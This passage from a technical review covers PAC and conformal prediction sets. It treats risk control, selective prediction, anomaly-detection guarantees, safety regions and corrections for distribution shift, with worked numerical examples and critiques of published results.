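They also compared their sets with a simple alternative that takes the most probable labels until the probabilities add up to 99 percent. This method has no guarantee, and it did not reliably keep the miss rate below 1 percent. On ImageNet with temperature scaling it came close, but its sets were much larger than those from a single calibrated threshold. When a network spreads its last few percent of probability over hundreds of labels, this method has to include most of them.

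The tracker takes two successive video frames and the box around an object in the first, and predicts the four coordinates of the object's box in the second. The network returns a normal distribution over the coordinates, so the prediction set is a four-dimensional ellipsoid. The paper's text gives 22,761 calibration examples, while a figure caption gives 5,000. The effects were similar to those for ImageNet. The theorem requires independent examples, but all the data came from 99 videos, and neighbouring frames look alike, so the guarantee for the tracker is weaker evidence than one would expect from so many examples.

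The robot was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A network predicts a normal distribution for its state after one time step, and Park and colleagues wanted a set for the whole path over 20 steps, with 5,000 simulated runs for calibration. Because errors build up along the path, they summed the predicted variances across steps. They also fitted a separate τ for each step. Temperature scaling reduced the set sizes substantially, especially for the largest sets, and summing the variances gave a smaller but still significant reduction. The sum is a rough approximation because it ignores how the dynamics can amplify an early error. A poor approximation makes the sets larger but can't invalidate them, because calibration takes the score as given.

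For the tracker and the robot, "size" meant the square root of the sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-axes, averaged over the 20 steps for the robot. This differs from volume. In two dimensions, a circle of radius 1 and an ellipse with half-axes 10 and 0.1 have the same area, but this measure gives 1.4 for the circle and 10 for the ellipse. The long ellipse may well be worse for collision avoidance, so the choice of measure should depend on how the set will be used.

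### Volume-optimal and structured sets

Because finding the smallest set among all possible shapes is infeasible, recent work fixes a family of shapes and looks for its smallest member. Gao and colleagues allow unions of up to m intervals. For every distribution, their algorithm comes close to the smallest total length such a union can have at the required coverage. It uses dynamic programming, and *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* (2025) also uses this method for unions of intervals. The algorithm in that paper adds one interval at a time and stores the shortest solution for each number of intervals and each required level of coverage, so it doesn't have to try every combination of endpoints.

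For outputs with several dimensions, Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, learn minimum-volume balls in a norm that they fit jointly with the prediction. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) learns sets with flat faces for an optimiser that plans for the worst case in the set. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs a classification score that trades average set size against the chance of returning exactly one label. Scenario optimisation is a different way to find minimum-volume sets, which uses the same samples to fit the shape and obtain the guarantee.

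These conformal methods come with the marginal guarantee, but the same nested family of sets can have a PAC guarantee if engineers learn the score on separate data and then choose T with the binomial tail. The resulting threshold is slightly higher.

A small set can still be hard to use. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) also counts the convex pieces that make up a set, because a planner that needs the worst point must search every piece. A list of labels can also be hard to use. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2025) shows a photograph whose standard set is balance beam, horizontal bar and parallel bars, and replaces those three labels with the single label "gymnastic apparatus".

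One method starts from a hierarchy of labels. For each input, it considers every selection of at most m entries whose total probability under the network is at least q, and takes the one that covers the fewest basic labels. Calibration sets q. A difficulty is that the sets are not nested, so allowing more error can add labels to a set. In one test, a language model had to give the year in which a building was completed, and the set could contain at most two intervals of years. At ε = 0.1, the set was 1979 and 1997–2019. At ε = 0.2, it was 1996–2001 and 2007–2020, which adds the years 1996 and 2020.

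The earlier proof for T fails without nesting. Zhang and colleagues fix a list of values of q and test them from highest to lowest. They stop at the first value with more than k calibration misses and use the value before it. The procedure can return a q whose true miss rate exceeds ε only if the first such q on the list passes the test. That q is a single fixed candidate, as with the threshold grid of Lee and colleagues, so the PAC guarantee holds with the same k as in the basic method, however many candidates are on the list.

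The correct answer to the question about the building was 1979. These are the sets at ε = 0.05:

| Intervals allowed | Set | Years in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1979–2019 | 41 |
| 2 | 1979–1980, 1997–2019 | 25 |
| 4 | 1979–1980, 1997, 2007, 2015–2019 | 9 |

A standard conformal set for this question contained six separate years, so describing the set more briefly makes it somewhat larger. At ε = 0.2, none of the structured sets contained 1979. The model answered only about 33 percent of the questions correctly, which explains the wide ranges. In almost every setting, the structured sets across 262 such questions were smaller than those of an earlier PAC method that forces nesting.

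*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses logic to shrink prediction sets. One of its test systems reads two handwritten digits and derives their sum. The method builds one set for the pair of digits and one for the sum, then deletes every sum that no pair in the first set can produce and every pair whose sum is not in the second. If both original sets contained the truth, the deletion cannot remove it, so the miss rate after deletion is at most the two original miss rates added together. The paper's guarantee is marginal, but the same argument works for PAC sets if one also adds the two sets' failure probabilities.

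For systems that recognise many concepts, the usual way to get a joint set is to divide the allowed miss rate among the concepts, which makes each concept's set larger. With 20 concepts and a joint ε of 0.05, each concept gets 0.0025. If the joint δ of 0.05 is also divided by 20, a PAC version needs 2,394 calibration examples per concept for a finite threshold, compared with 59 when there is only one concept.

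### Signs of a useless set

The clearest warning signs are frequent empty sets, which make the average size misleadingly small, and sets that contain most of the possible outputs.

The average set size can be small even when some sets are very large. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels returns one label for 95 percent of images and 200 labels for the rest. The average is about 11 and the median is 1, but neither figure shows that the set is too large to act on for one image in twenty. If those are the night images, a car that relies on the classifier cannot drive at night. A report on set size should include the upper percentiles and separate figures for the conditions that matter. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) criticises judging intervals only by coverage and average length. For verification, the most useful figure is often the share of inputs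 on which the set is small enough for the system to act.

Small sets can also be wrong in the cases where errors matter most. Park and colleagues applied their method to alarms from a children's hospital, with 1,000 calibration examples, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.00001. Suppressing every alarm whose prediction set contained only "false alarm" removed 176 of 630 false alarms, but also 13 of 187 true ones. Those 13 were the only misses among 817 test alarms, a rate of 1.6 percent, so the sets met their target. But the paper also claims that a suppressed alarm is false with probability at least 98 percent, which does not follow from the guarantee, and 6.9 percent of the 189 suppressed alarms were real.

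## Setting a limit on risk and deciding which inputs to accept

The prediction sets for hospital alarms met their 2 percent limit, but every miss was a real alarm that nobody would have heard. The opposite mistake, leaving "false alarm" out of a set, would only have sent a nurse to a child who was fine. A miss rate counts both mistakes equally, so a user who wants to limit harm has to assign a number to the harm from each.

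### Counting harm instead of misses

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, replace the miss rate with an average loss. Their example is a classifier for MRI scans, with a loss of 100 if the set leaves out a stroke and 0.1 if it leaves out "normal". Write L(y, C) for the loss when the true output is y and the set is C. The risk of a threshold T is the expected loss on a new input, and the guarantee limits this risk to ε:

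R(T) = E[ L(y, C_T(x)) ]

Pr over Z { R(T) ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − δ

If the loss is 1 for every miss and 0 otherwise, R(T) is the miss rate and this is the ordinary PAC guarantee. The method allows other losses as long as the loss never rises when the set grows. The user proceeds as follows:

1. For each T, compute the average loss on the calibration set.
2. From that average, compute an upper confidence bound, which is a number that lies below the true risk at that T with probability at most δ.
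3. Start at the highest T and lower it for as long as the bound stays under ε.

As with the miss rate, the search needs no correction for trying many thresholds. If the risk changes continuously with T, the search can end at a threshold whose risk is above ε only if the bound was wrong at the one fixed threshold where the risk equals ε, which happens with probability at most δ.

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 labelled scans. It divides the losses by 100, so a missed stroke counts 1 and a missed "normal" counts 0.001, and it adds a loss of 0.5 for a missed tumour. It wants ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. One bound for losses between 0 and 1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the average calibration loss is r, the upper bound U is the number above r that solves

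n [ r ln(r/U) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − U)) ] = ln(1/δ)

| T | Strokes missed | Tumours missed | Normals missed | Average loss | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 14 | 12 | 20 | 0.40% | 0.66% |
| 3.5 | 20 | 18 | 40 | 0.58% | 0.88% |
| 3.0 | 26 | 24 | 70 | 0.76% | 1.10% |

The hospital chooses 3.5 from these three thresholds. An ordinary PAC prediction set with the same ε and δ is allowed to miss at most 38 of the 5,000 scans, regardless of their labels, so none of the three thresholds would qualify.

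This result should concern the hospital because, if only 100 of the 5,000 scans show a stroke, the chosen threshold misses a fifth of the strokes. The average loss is low mainly because strokes are rare. To limit the share of strokes missed, the hospital has to calibrate on the stroke scans alone. With 100 of those scans and ε = δ = 0.05, the prediction sets can miss at most one stroke among them.

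The score can also include the losses. Bates and colleagues prove that if the network's probabilities are right, the sets with the smallest average size for a given risk contain the labels whose loss times probability exceeds a cut-off. For a scan with probabilities of 0.96 for normal, 0.03 for stroke and 0.01 for tumour, the products are 0.00096, 0.03 and 0.005. "Stroke" enters the set first and "normal" last, so the set may leave out the most likely label, and a doctor who reads it as a list of likely diagnoses would misunderstand it.

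In their ImageNet experiment, Bates and colleagues kept the plain probability score and gave each of the 1,000 labels a random loss between 0 and 1. With 30,000 calibration photographs and ε = δ = 0.1, the sets controlled the risk as guaranteed over 100 random splits of the data. For photographs of several objects, they defined the loss as the fraction of the objects that the set leaves out, and with 4,000 calibration photographs they kept its average to 10 percent.

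The choice of bound can determine whether any threshold passes. The simplest version of Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss. In the hospital example this is 0.017, so even a threshold with zero calibration loss would fail. Bates and colleagues advise using the exact binomial bound when every loss is 0 or 1. For other losses they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which can be explained with a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, scan by scan, that the losses will be below some value R. If the true risk is R or more, the odds are never in the gambler's favour, and the chance of ever holding more than 1/δ units is at most δ. Holding more than that is therefore good evidence that the true risk is below R, and the upper bound is the smallest R for which this happens. When the losses vary little, the gambler can stake more, which makes the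 bound tighter.

Bates and colleagues consider a calibration set large enough when the bound is within 10 percent of the true risk. In their simulations, this took about 1,000 examples for a risk of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001.

The loss needs a maximum, or some other restriction on its distribution. Without one, no finite sample gives a useful bound on the risk. An accident that happens once in a million uses and causes a loss of a million units adds 1 to the risk, and 5,000 calibration examples will almost certainly not include it. Dividing all losses by the largest possible loss meets the mathematical requirement, but it divides ε by the same number, so the user needs far more data.

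### Accepting some inputs and refusing the rest

A system may have no use for a set and need either one label or none. In selective prediction, the component returns its top label if that label's score is at most T. Otherwise it refuses, and the input goes to a person or a fallback. What the user now wants to limit is the error rate among accepted inputs:

Pr(wrong | accepted) = Pr(wrong and accepted) / Pr(accepted)

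Lowering T reduces both the number of errors and the number of accepted inputs, so the error rate among accepted inputs can rise. Suppose low sun produces a few images that the car's network labels "clear road" with near certainty although someone is crossing. Out of 1,000 images, a loose threshold accepts 800, of which 16 are mislabeled, an error rate of 2 percent. A stricter one accepts 400 with 12 mislabeled (3 percent), and the strictest accepts 100 with 10 mislabeled (10 percent). Each stricter threshold removes some errors but a larger share of the correct labels.

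Lee and colleagues prove that the error rate cannot rise in this way if the confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers given with confidence 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other value. Refusing the least confident answers then always removes the ones most likely to be wrong. But users who could rely on perfect calibration would have little need for a statistical guarantee.

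The search argument for prediction sets fails here, because thresholds on both sides of a good one may be bad. Instead, the team can test each candidate separately and divide δ among the tests, as for a choice between several scores. This is called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each test gets 0.0025. At ε = 0.05, a candidate that makes no errors then needs 117 accepted examples to pass, because 0.95^117 is just under 0.0025. A single candidate would need 59. Refused examples do not count, so if a threshold accepts 30 percent of inputs, the team has to label about 390 to get 117 accepted ones. With 500 accepted examples, the correction lowers the number of permitted errors from 16 to 11.

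A team can use the full δ for every test, instead of dividing it, by testing the candidates in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure, as Zhang and colleagues do for structured sets. The order matters because, in the low-sun example, a team that starts with the strictest threshold will probably see it fail and then have to refuse every input.

### Separate limits on false alarms and missed anomalies

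Many monitors give each input an anomaly score and compare it with a cut-off to classify the input as normal or anomalous. *PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adds guarantees to any such detector by calibrating two values. It computes A from normal examples so that at most a fraction ε of normal inputs score above it, and B from labelled anomalies so that at most a fraction ε of anomalies score below it. Both calibrations use the binomial tail, so at ε = δ = 0.05 each needs at least 59 examples, and the probability that at least one guarantee fails is at most 0.10.

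If the detector separates the classes well, B is at least as high as A, and any cut-off between them satisfies both limits. If the classes overlap too much, A is higher than B. The detector then returns "anomalous" above A, "normal" below B, and both labels in between.

One of their tests treats bald people as the anomalies among photographs of celebrities. The original detector missed 2.9 percent of the anomalies but raised false alarms on 45.6 percent of the other photographs. With ε = 0.05 for each error, the two calibrated cut-offs gave error rates of 2.6 and 4.2 percent but left an ambiguous zone between them. To remove this zone, Li and colleagues raise ε in steps of 0.1 until B reaches A. This happened at 0.15, where a single cut-off missed 12.1 percent of anomalies and flagged 9.7 percent of normal photographs. They had to raise ε to 0.25 and 0.35 on two other datasets, and to 0.4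 or 0.5 on spacecraft telemetry, which makes the guarantee there weak.

This search keeps δ unchanged, although the calibration data determine where it stops. If A is too low by chance, the search stops earlier, so it favours the samples that the guarantee is meant to exclude. A stricter version would list the levels in advance and divide δ among them.

Li and colleagues compared their method, PAC-Wrap, with standard conformal prediction, calibrated separately for each class, on handwritten digits with 8 as the anomaly. Over 300 resampled calibration sets, the conformal cut-offs exceeded the 5 percent limit on false alarms in roughly 40 percent of trials and the limit on missed anomalies in roughly 55 percent. PAC-Wrap exceeded either limit in at most about 2 percent of trials. The trade-off was a larger ambiguous zone, which contained 34.5 percent of the images, compared with 22.2 percent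 for conformal prediction.

PAC-Wrap limits the share of anomalies that pass as normal and the share of normal inputs that it flags, but not the share of normal inputs that end up in the ambiguous zone. Its two rates also don't directly give the error rate among accepted inputs, which depends on how common anomalies are too. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous and both rates are 5 percent, only about 0.005 percent of the inputs labelled normal are anomalies, but 98 percent of the alarms are false, and staff will soon ignore them.

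### Language models that can decline to answer

A prediction set for a language model would have to list possible answers, and each answer can be phrased in countless ways. Lee and colleagues instead let the model return either its answer or "I don't know", and limit the error rate among the answers it gives. They count an answer as correct if the reference answer follows from it. Requiring identical wording is too strict. A method calibrated that way rejected the answer that Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy because the reference gives his name as Thomas Andrew Felton.

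Checking whether one sentence follows from another takes human labour, so people label only part of the calibration data. A second model labels the rest, and a PAC threshold on its score limits how often it marks a wrong answer as correct. The final bound on the error rate combines that limit with binomial bounds on the other estimated quantities. If no threshold meets the user's ε, the algorithm returns the lowest bound it can prove.

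The experiments used questions from the Natural Questions dataset and two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.02. The single-threshold version could not meet the limit for either model when the score was the probability the model gave to its own answer, but it could when the score measured agreement among several answers generated for the same question. With the full method, which chooses between the two scores or combines them, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73 percent of the questions and Alpaca answered 32 percent.

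The reported error rates are 15.9 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 6.9 percent for Alpaca. Alpaca's rate is oddly low, since the algorithm searches for a threshold that brings the error rate close to the limit, and Alpaca was already declining two thirds of the questions. Dividing each error rate by the share of questions answered gives about 22 percent for both models, so the paper may have reported errors as a share of all questions, not just those answered. Both models' error rates are below 25 percent under either interpretation.

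The guarantee covers only the error rate on accepted questions. It does not limit how many questions the model declines that it would have answered correctly, and if the score cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the model will almost never answer. An error rate of one in four is also far higher than most users would accept from a reference source.

### Safety regions in the input space

An engineer may want to know in advance under which conditions a system is safe. In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) study platoons of vehicles that follow each other closely. An input describes the speeds, distances and braking force when the leading vehicle brakes, and it is unsafe if two vehicles then come too close. They train a classifier to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones and add an adjustable number that sets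 the size of the region classified as safe. They then shrink this region until it contains at most k unsafe calibration examples, where k is calculated from the binomial tail.

Their text describes the result as a limit on the probability that an input is unsafe given that it lies in the region. The theorem limits something weaker:

Pr(unsafe and in the region) ≤ ε

With n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, the region may contain 38 unsafe calibration examples. If it contains 100 examples in all, 38 percent of the inputs in the "safe" region could be unsafe. If the whole calibration set has 38 unsafe examples or fewer, the theorem allows the region to include every possible input. To bound the error rate inside the region, an engineer has to divide ε by the share of inputs that fall in it. Keeping that rate to 1 percent in a region that holds a fifth of all inputs requires an ε of 0.002 and a lower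 confidence bound on the region's share of inputs.

The advantage of the weaker quantity is that it can only fall as the region shrinks, so adjusting the size of the region needs no correction. Choosing between classifiers does need one, because their regions are not nested. Carlevaro and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction and keep the region that contains the most safe calibration examples. In one example they compared 27 settings at δ = 0.000001, so the corrected failure probability was only 0.000027. Their method is designed to keep safe inputs in the region, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many are left out.

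*Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) defines a conformal safety region as all inputs whose conformal prediction set contains only the label "safe". An unsafe input in this region is a miss, so the probability that an input is both unsafe and in the region is again at most ε. This guarantee is marginal unless the engineer chooses T with the binomial tail. Either way, to bound the probability that an input in the region is unsafe, the engineer must still divide ε by the probability that an input falls in the region, a step Park and colleagues skipped in their claim about suppressed hospital alarms.

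### Learning boxes of inputs with RF-ProVe

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) looks for the inputs on which a network produces a chosen output, such as a particular steering command. Computing this set exactly is infeasible for all but small networks. The paper's method, RF-ProVe, samples 20,000 inputs, runs the network on them and trains many shallow decision trees on the results. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes in which every sample produced the chosen output, draws n fresh inputs from each, and discards a box if the network gives a different output on any of them. Fresh labelled samples are easy to get because the network itself supplies the labels.

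For an error level of ε = 0.005 inside a box and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379. The paper's total of under 1.5 million samples for 1,024 boxes implies that each box gets the full δ of 0.001. If all 1,024 candidate boxes were bad, about one could still pass. Dividing δ by 1,024 would raise n to 2,761, so a guarantee for all the boxes together needs only about twice as many samples.

RF-ProVe also has a shortcut that weakens the argument. If a box already contains n training samples, RF-ProVe uses those instead of drawing fresh ones. They are not an independent test, because the tree was fitted to choose borders for the box that would make those samples agree.

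Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP, a sound method whose boxes contain no errors at all. The hardest task was a network that steers an aircraft back into formation, with the goal of covering 90 percent of the region:

| Method | Boxes | Region covered | Error inside the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |
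| RF-ProVe without fresh samples | 308 | 90.3% | 3.4% | 39 s |

On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, leaving out the fresh samples raised the error only from 0.3 to 0.39 percent.

RF-ProVe is meant to limit both the error inside the accepted region and the share of the correct region that it leaves out. The limit on error is more convincing, because the theorem on coverage assumes that the correct region consists of sufficiently large boxes and that the training sample fills every small cell of the input space. For a network with four inputs and the tree depth used in the experiments, the theorem would require more than 1.4 billion training samples instead of 20,000. The coverage figures in the table come from a separate sample of 10,000 inputs.

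Both rates are shares of volume, which treats every point in a box as equally likely. The inputs a car or an aircraft encounters are not spread evenly, and most of them could fall in the 0.3 percent of a box that is wrong. RF-ProVe also checks only whether the network produces the chosen output, so that output may itself be the wrong thing to do.

### Choosing ε and δ

Even when calibration succeeds, a miss rate limit of 1 percent (ε = 0.01) permits an average of 10,000 misses a day for a component used a million times a day. At the 0.71 percent miss rate expected of the ImageNet classifier, there would be 7,100 a day.

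A better way to set the error level is to divide the number of failures the operator can accept by the number of uses. The table assumes a million uses a day and gives the smallest calibration set that supports each error level, with no misses allowed.

| ε | Average misses per day, at most | Minimum examples, δ = 0.05 | Minimum examples, δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 299 | 1,146 |
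| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 11,508 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 29,956 | 115,124 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 3.0 million | 11.5 million |

Few teams can label three million examples by hand. If a failure can kill someone, calibrating one component will usually not achieve the required failure rate, and other parts of the system have to catch its misses. But many misses are harmless. If the true label is "pedestrian" and the set contains only "cyclist", the car still brakes. With a loss that counts only harmful misses, the user can apply the limit ε to those alone.

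When the component can refuse inputs, the risk limit can also be compared with the cost of refusing. Suppose a person can check a refused input for 2 dollars and an error costs 500. Accepting an input saves money on average only if its chance of being wrong is below 2/500, or 0.4 percent. A limit of ε = 0.01 among accepted inputs would allow an average loss of 5 dollars per input to save a 2-dollar check. A limit of 0.004 ensures that accepting at least breaks even on average, although some accepted inputs may still have more than a 0.4 percent chance of being wrong.

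The right δ depends on the number of calibrations, because each one has a chance of up to δ of producing a component that exceeds its error level. A company that calibrates 200 components at δ = 0.05 should expect up to 10 such components on average, and their error rates will stay too high until someone recalibrates them. At δ = 0.0001, the expected number is at most 0.02. Recalibrating every month adds twelve calibrations a year for each component, and setting separate limits for strokes and tumours, or for false alarms and missed anomalies, adds more.

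Bates and colleagues suggest 10 percent as a representative δ. That seems too high for anything safety-critical, given how few extra examples a very small δ requires. A team with spare labels should therefore make δ very small first, then use the remaining labels to lower ε.

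## Checking that the guarantee covers future inputs

The guarantee of a PAC prediction set covers new inputs if they are drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. If a team collected its road images in Arizona in summer, the guarantee covers other summer road images from Arizona. It limits the average miss rate over those images, not the miss rate for one image or one kind of image. A verifier therefore needs to know how the inputs in use will differ from the calibration set and how much that could raise the miss rate.

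### When the mix of inputs changes

In one car's calibration data, 90 percent of the images are clear and 10 percent show fog. The prediction sets miss the true label of 1 percent of the clear images and 41 percent of the fog images. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5 percent, so the sets meet ε = 0.05. In winter, half of all images show fog. The miss rate rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 41 = 21 percent, although the network, the threshold T and the fog are unchanged.

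A simple bound limits the damage. Let w(x, y) be the factor by which the frequency of the pair (x, y) has changed, and suppose that no factor is above B. Then

Pr after (miss) = E before [ w(x, y) · 1{miss} ] ≤ B · Pr before (miss) ≤ Bε

where 1{miss} is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Here fog images became 5 times as frequent and clear images 0.56 times, so B = 5 and the bound is 25 percent. The miss rate would actually reach 25 percent if all the misses had been on fog images.

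If calibration succeeded, the bound holds for every new distribution with this B, so applying it doesn't add to the failure probability. A team that expects such a change can calibrate at ε/B. With B = 5 and ε = δ = 0.05, that means calibrating at 0.01, which needs at least 299 examples instead of 59 and makes the sets larger even for clear images. The bound doesn't help with conditions that are missing from the calibration distribution. For example, B is infinite if the car drives in snow but the calibration images come from a place where it never snows.

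### Single images and groups of images

The same argument limits the miss rate within every group of inputs, including groups the team hasn't identified. A group with a share g of the calibration distribution becomes 1/g times as frequent if the car encounters only that group, so the miss rate within it is at most ε/g. To keep that rate at or below 5 percent in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs, the team can calibrate at ε = 0.005, which requires at least 598 examples at δ = 0.05.

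Smaller groups need a smaller error level, and a single image makes up practically none of the distribution. Vovk proved in 2012 that a guarantee for every single image, whatever the distribution, forces the prediction sets to be nearly useless. A thousand calibration images contain almost no information about a region of inputs with a probability of one in a million. The labels there could be anything, so a method that has to work for every distribution must allow for all of them. A guarantee for each image therefore requires an added assumption, such as that similar images have similar labels, and a defense of that assumption.

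Calibration by group is a practical compromise, and Park and colleagues note that their 2021 method extends readily to it. The team chooses the groups in advance and computes a separate T from the calibration examples in each. With 100 fog images and ε = δ = 0.05, the fog threshold can miss the true label of at most one image. If the guarantees for fog and clear images must hold together, each gets a δ of 0.025, and the fog threshold cannot miss any. When both guarantees hold, the miss rate stays below 5 percent for any mix of fog and clear weather. The car also has to detect fog to choose the right threshold.

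The number of labeled examples needed rises with the number of groups. With 20 groups and a joint δ of 0.05, each group needs at least 117 examples. If one group makes up 1 percent of the images, the team must label about 11,700 random images or search specifically for images from that group. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same trade-off when images are grouped by how likely the network's label is to be right. Finer groups bring the guarantee closer to one for each single image, but they leave fewer examples in each group, which makes the prediction sets larger.

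The groups can also be labels. Each label y then has its own threshold and enters the set if its score is at most that threshold, so the car needs no fog detector. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures how much a joint PAC guarantee for all labels enlarges the sets. With 79, 99 and 149 labelled examples from the new conditions, the sets were 4.4, 2.9 and 2.3 times as large as those from ordinary calibration by label. Calibrating by label on old data alone did not keep every label near its target. That method assumes that the distribution of images within each label stays the same, which is false when, for example, photographs of dogs give way to sketches.

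### Four kinds of change and their repairs

Researchers have repaired the guarantee for particular kinds of change. Every repair assumes that something else stays fixed.

| What changes | What must stay the same | Data needed from the new conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each input occurs (covariate shift) | The probability of each label, given the input | Unlabelled inputs | PAC, if the weight intervals are valid |
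| How often each label occurs (label shift) | The distribution of inputs for each label | Unlabelled inputs | PAC |
| The task, such as a new region (meta-learning) | The distribution that tasks come from | A few labelled examples | PAC for most new tasks |
| Each input, by at most a distance r (adversarial attack) | The distribution of inputs before the attack | None | Marginal, as published |

### Covariate shift

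The fog example is a covariate shift if a given image has the same correct label in winter as in summer. Park and colleagues use rejection sampling to turn the old calibration set into a sample from the new conditions:

1. For each calibration input x, compute the importance weight w(x), the factor by which its frequency has changed.
2. Keep the example with probability w(x)/B and discard it otherwise.
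3. Choose T from the kept examples with the binomial tail.

From 100 fog images and 900 clear ones, rejection sampling keeps every fog image and each clear image with probability 1/9. This leaves about 200 images, half of them with fog. The kept images are independent draws from the winter distribution, so the original proof applies. With 200 examples and ε = δ = 0.05, the prediction sets may miss the true label on at most four.

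Calibrating on all 1,000 images at ε/B = 0.01 also permits four misses, but misses on any of the 900 clear images count toward the four. The two thresholds would be close in this example because nearly all misses are on fog images. If fog were no harder than clear weather, rejection sampling would allow a calibration miss rate of 2 percent, while the simple bound would allow only 0.4 percent.

The true weights for camera images are unknown, so Park and colleagues estimate them by training a second network to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input the probability g of being old, the estimated weight is 1/g − 1. They sort the inputs into ten bins by this estimate and count the old and new inputs in each. Suppose the fog bin contains 100 of 1,000 old images and 500 of 1,000 new ones. The 95 percent intervals for these shares are 8.2 to 12.0 percent and 46.9 to 53.1 percent,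 so the weight is between 3.9 and 6.5. For each candidate T, the algorithm then uses the worst case within these ranges, with the highest weight for examples that the set misses and the lowest for those it contains. The total failure probability is the δ for the intervals plus the δ for the threshold.

The intervals are valid only if the probability densities are roughly constant within each bin. The number of bins needed to guarantee this grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An image has thousands of dimensions, so the ten bins are a heuristic, and the PAC guarantee for images depends on an assumption that a verifier can hardly check.

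The heuristic did work in the experiments. One test used DomainNet, a collection of images with 345 labels in six styles. Park and colleagues trained and calibrated a network on all the styles, then used it on only one. Another test used ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions, such as noise. The researchers set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, with 50,000 calibration examples for DomainNet and 20,000 for ImageNet. The table gives the miss rate and the average number of labels per set.

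| New inputs | No correction | Calibrated at ε/B | Rejection sampling with weight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images | 7.9%, 8.7 labels | 3.2%, 47.8 labels | 6.8%, 11.8 labels |
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13.1 labels | 2.0%, 141.7 labels | 7.8%, 40.3 labels |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36.4 labels | 0%, 345 labels | 7.8%, 216.4 labels |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 12.7%, 9.3 labels | 0%, 1,000 labels | 6.1%, 35.8 labels |

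Rejection sampling kept the error rate within the limit in every row, but a set of 216 labels out of 345 is useless in practice. The network mislabels 71 percent of the infographics, and calibration cannot correct those mistakes. Calibrating at ε/B returned every label in two of the rows. With 20,000 examples, this method must return every label once B exceeds about 170. A version of rejection sampling that treated the estimated weights as exact had error rates slightly above 10 percent on sketches, paintings and infographics.

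Rejection sampling discards most of the data when B is large, and two teams with the same calibration set get different thresholds because the choice of examples is random. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, keeps every example and counts it by its weight. T is the lowest threshold at which the examples scoring above it hold at most ε − γ of the total weight. The safety margin γ can be

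γ = B √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

and the result is a PAC guarantee without any random step. This margin is large. With B = 4 and ε = δ = 0.05, it falls below ε only from about 9,600 examples on, and a sharper version in the paper needs 1,100. Rejection sampling needs 59 kept examples, or about 236 in total, so it is still the better choice for small samples.

The weighted method is more attractive when a large weight affects few inputs. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05 percent of the inputs to 1 percent. B is then 21, and rejection sampling keeps only about 5 percent of the calibration set. But the average weight over the 5 percent of new inputs with the highest weights is only 5.2. The main term of Pournaderi's best bound depends on this average, so the effective sample size in that term falls by a factor of about 5 rather than 21. The user still has to know B, because it appears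 in the smaller terms. The largest weight in a sample is not a proven upper limit, because the next input may have a larger one.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers a family of changes at once, including changes in the labels for a given input. The user specifies the family of possible weight functions, and the sets' coverage then approaches the target for every function in the family with weights up to B. The theorem holds with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, but it has an unspecified constant, so an engineer can't use it to calculate how many examples are enough.

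### Label shift

During an epidemic, the share of ill patients rises, but the illness looks the same on a scan as before. This breaks the covariate-shift assumption that the probability of illness given a scan stays the same. If a scan is too blurred to carry any information, the patient has a 10 percent chance of being ill when 10 percent of patients are ill, and a 40 percent chance when 40 percent are.

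Label shift is easier to correct because it needs one weight per label instead of one per image, and a hospital can work out these weights without new labels. Suppose the model classifies 80 percent of ill patients and 5 percent of healthy ones as ill, and now classifies 35 percent of all patients as ill. If s is the true share of ill patients, then 0.8s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.35, so s = 0.4. If 10 percent were ill in the calibration data, the weight is 4 for "ill" and 0.67 for "healthy".

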